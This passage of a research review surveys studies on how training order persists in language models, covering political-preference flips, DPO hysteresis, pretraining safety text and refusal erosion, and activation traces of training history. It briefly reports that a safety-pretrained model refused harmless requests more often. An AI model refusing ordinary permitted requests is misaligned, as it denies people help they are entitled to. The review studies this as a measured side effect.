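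GRPO probably failed for a simpler reason. A model trained only on Republican answers hardly ever samples a Democratic one, and GRPO can't reward an answer the model doesn't give, even if every reward favours Democrats.

Models trained with both DPO and GRPO were often harder to change. The table shows how many of the eleven starting versions never reached equal agreement with any final mixture.

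| Model | SFT, DPO, GRPO | SFT, GRPO, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8 | 0 |

These models had two stages of training on the original mixture before the researchers tried to change them, while the models in the earlier table had only one. The extra training could therefore explain some of their resistance. The comparison between the two orders doesn't have this problem, but the direction of the difference varies by model. The researchers repeated only the amplification test with different seeds, so the smaller differences here may be due to chance.

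### The same side, but easier to push back

The researchers tested whether models that side with the same group after different training histories hold that position equally firmly. They pressured 297 versions of Llama and counted how many answers flipped to the opposing group's. The table covers versions that sided with Democrats after three stages of training.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt demands the opposing answer | Last stage's update halved | Further training on 40 opposing examples |
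|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 57% | 83% |

Models that began neutral followed the prompt most often. Models that began Republican followed it less often, but forty Republican examples were enough to switch most of their answers back. This suggests that later training had reversed their answers without removing whatever made the old ones easy to relearn. Halving the last update has a less surprising effect, because it moves the model partway back to its state before the last stage.

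The groups may also differ in how strongly they favoured Democrats at the end, since any agreement score above 0.6 counted as Democratic. A weaker preference should be easier to flip whatever its history. When further training followed only two earlier stages, the flip rates were much closer, at 37% for models that began Republican and 26% for those that began Democratic. But Qwen and OLMo showed the same general pattern as Llama. Further training flipped 55% of answers in Qwen models whose first preference had changed and 20% in those that had kept it, and the figures for OLMo were 64% and 26%.

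It is less clear whether these preferences are political opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the relationship between the training mixture and the agreement score usually reversed too, so the models seem to have learned partly which option numbers to choose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* is therefore better evidence about how learned answers persist than about how values persist.

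### Returning to an earlier DPO setting

A system shows hysteresis if changing a setting and then changing it back doesn't restore the original state. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested DPO for hysteresis using Mistral 7B. Pollanen trained the model either for 200 steps with β at 0.01, or for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, with five seeds for each route. Pollanen then measured how strongly each model preferred right answers to wrong ones, where a positive score meant it preferred the right ones.

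| Test | Directly to 0.01 | Through 0.02 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The indirect route gave worse results on all three tests, but it was also twice as long. If DPO gradually damages these abilities, 400 steps at 0.01 throughout could have done the same harm. Pollanen doesn't report that control run, which would separate the effect of the earlier setting from the effect of extra training.

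The measurements also relied on only three logic questions and two questions about false claims. Elsewhere in the study, Mistral's logic score changed sign between seeds at the same β. A rank-based test on the logic scores gave p = 0.0625, which is the lowest value possible with five pairs, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold with five seeds.

When DPO runs to convergence on mixed judgments, a higher β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, so Pollanen's description of a higher β as stronger alignment pressure is debatable.

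### A difference that appears only with more training

*Similar Models Learn Differently* avoids the problem of unequal training. The researchers took a version of OLMo 2 1B partly trained on 49 billion tokens of text and made copies that differed only in the next 500 million tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which described harmful requests and included unsafe drafts with critiques or revisions. All copies then had the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

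After SFT, the web and safety copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions, and the safety copy was not ahead on any of them. The researchers then trained both with DPO on the same 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which reward general helpfulness. Averaged over three seeds, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy. The difference between the two drops was much larger than the variation between seeds.

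GRPO gave a similar result on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. During this training, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy, so a difference in how well they learned the task can't explain why the web copy's rate fell further.

The researchers also trained some models on safety text followed by filtered web text, and others in the reverse order. When the safety text came last, DPO lowered refusals by an average of 20.9 points across three tests. When it came first, DPO lowered them by 35.9 points, about as much as in models trained without safety text. The 500 million tokens of web text that followed seem to have erased most of the safety text's benefit, although another early influence in the same project survived SFT.

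The content of the text also mattered. Mathematical text gave no protection, and neither did text about how AI models should behave, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. The models therefore don't seem to have just memorised refusal phrases, but the experiments don't show what they learned instead.

The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, and it scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The lasting effect of the safety training was a tendency to refuse, which helps only when refusing is the right response.

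### Traces of training order inside a model

A model's internal activations can also carry information about its training order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people, but the researchers replaced each name with a meaningless string so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They then asked the model about these strings and averaged its activations for each set. The six averages lined up in training order along one direction in activation space.

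A simple classifier trained on the activations distinguished the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in the classifier's training data. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Position along the line therefore seems to reflect when the model was last trained on something more than when it was first trained on it.

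The researchers then trained the model on all six sets shuffled together, for 30 passes through the data. This training did not reward keeping the sets apart, but the classifier still reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they shuffled the data from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. The trace was much weaker for individual training examples. A classifier correctly identified which of two stages had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it did no better than chance.

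A classifier can find information that the model never uses. After extra training to report which of two training stages a string came from, the model was right about 80% of the time on strings left out of that extra training, so it can learn to use the trace. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't claim that it does so in ordinary use. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the trace and check whether the model's answers change, as Armstrong did with the direction that carried a model's first answer.

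Sweeney found that training models on two datasets in opposite orders left a trace of the order in their weights. Being able to tell which model had which history doesn't by itself show that users would notice a difference.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) measured both internal differences and behaviour in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each pair of networks started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits in the same sequence, so recency alone can't explain any remaining difference.

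In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, with scores within 0.2 points of each other. Their internal representations still differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. The difference did not fade in the five pairs that continued for 50,000 shared updates, where it was 0.190. New classifiers trained on the two networks' representations performed almost equally well when they had enough examples, so the networks seem to have organised much the same information in different ways.

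Mutlu did not compare networks trained on the tasks in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. Those networks might also end up with different representations, because a small early disturbance can grow during training. The results therefore show that an early difference can last, but not that reversing the tasks matters more than reshuffling the images.

### What equal scores leave open

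Equal scores show that two models do equally well, on average, on one test at one time, but the models can still disagree about individual cases. After 10,000 shared updates, Mutlu's networks were about 98.5% accurate but gave different answers on 2.7% of images. Two networks with that accuracy would disagree on about 3% of images if they never got the same image wrong, so few of their errors were on the same images.

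Models with similar scores can also influence other models differently. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences as teachers, and trained smaller models on their answers to ordinary questions, such as mathematics problems. The students' opinions shifted towards their teachers', even though the training data contained no opinion questions. The shift was small. Students of opposite teachers differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points, while the teachers differed by 62.8 points. The shift was largest for teachers trained with SFT and GRPO and smallest for those trained with SFT and DPO, even though the teachers' agreement scores were within 0.1 of each other for each pair of groups.

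A developer choosing between two models with equal scores could test for hidden differences by giving a copy of each the same short further training. This would have revealed the difference between the web and safety copies of OLMo, which ordinary tests after SFT did not. The test would only show how the models respond to the kind of further training the developer tried.

The language models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, and most learned from narrow data. The opinion models, for example, usually answered with a single number. When they wrote out their reasoning first, their opinions followed the training mixture much more closely and the amplification mostly disappeared. Today's leading models usually reason before they answer, so the amplification figures are a poor guide to their behavior.

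The pretraining study offers the most direct evidence about scale because it repeated the experiment on later versions of the same model. After 49 billion tokens of earlier training, the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points. The reduction was 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion.

The fading may depend on the safety text's share of the total training text, not on how much the model has already trained. In a model already trained on 49 billion tokens, cutting the safety text from 500 million tokens to 5 million also removed nearly all of the benefit, while 50 million still had a clear effect. This suggests that the necessary share is roughly 0.1% to 1% of earlier training. If the same share applies to a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, a developer would need 4 to 40 billion tokens of safety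 text. The researchers had 219 million, which they repeated to reach 500 million.
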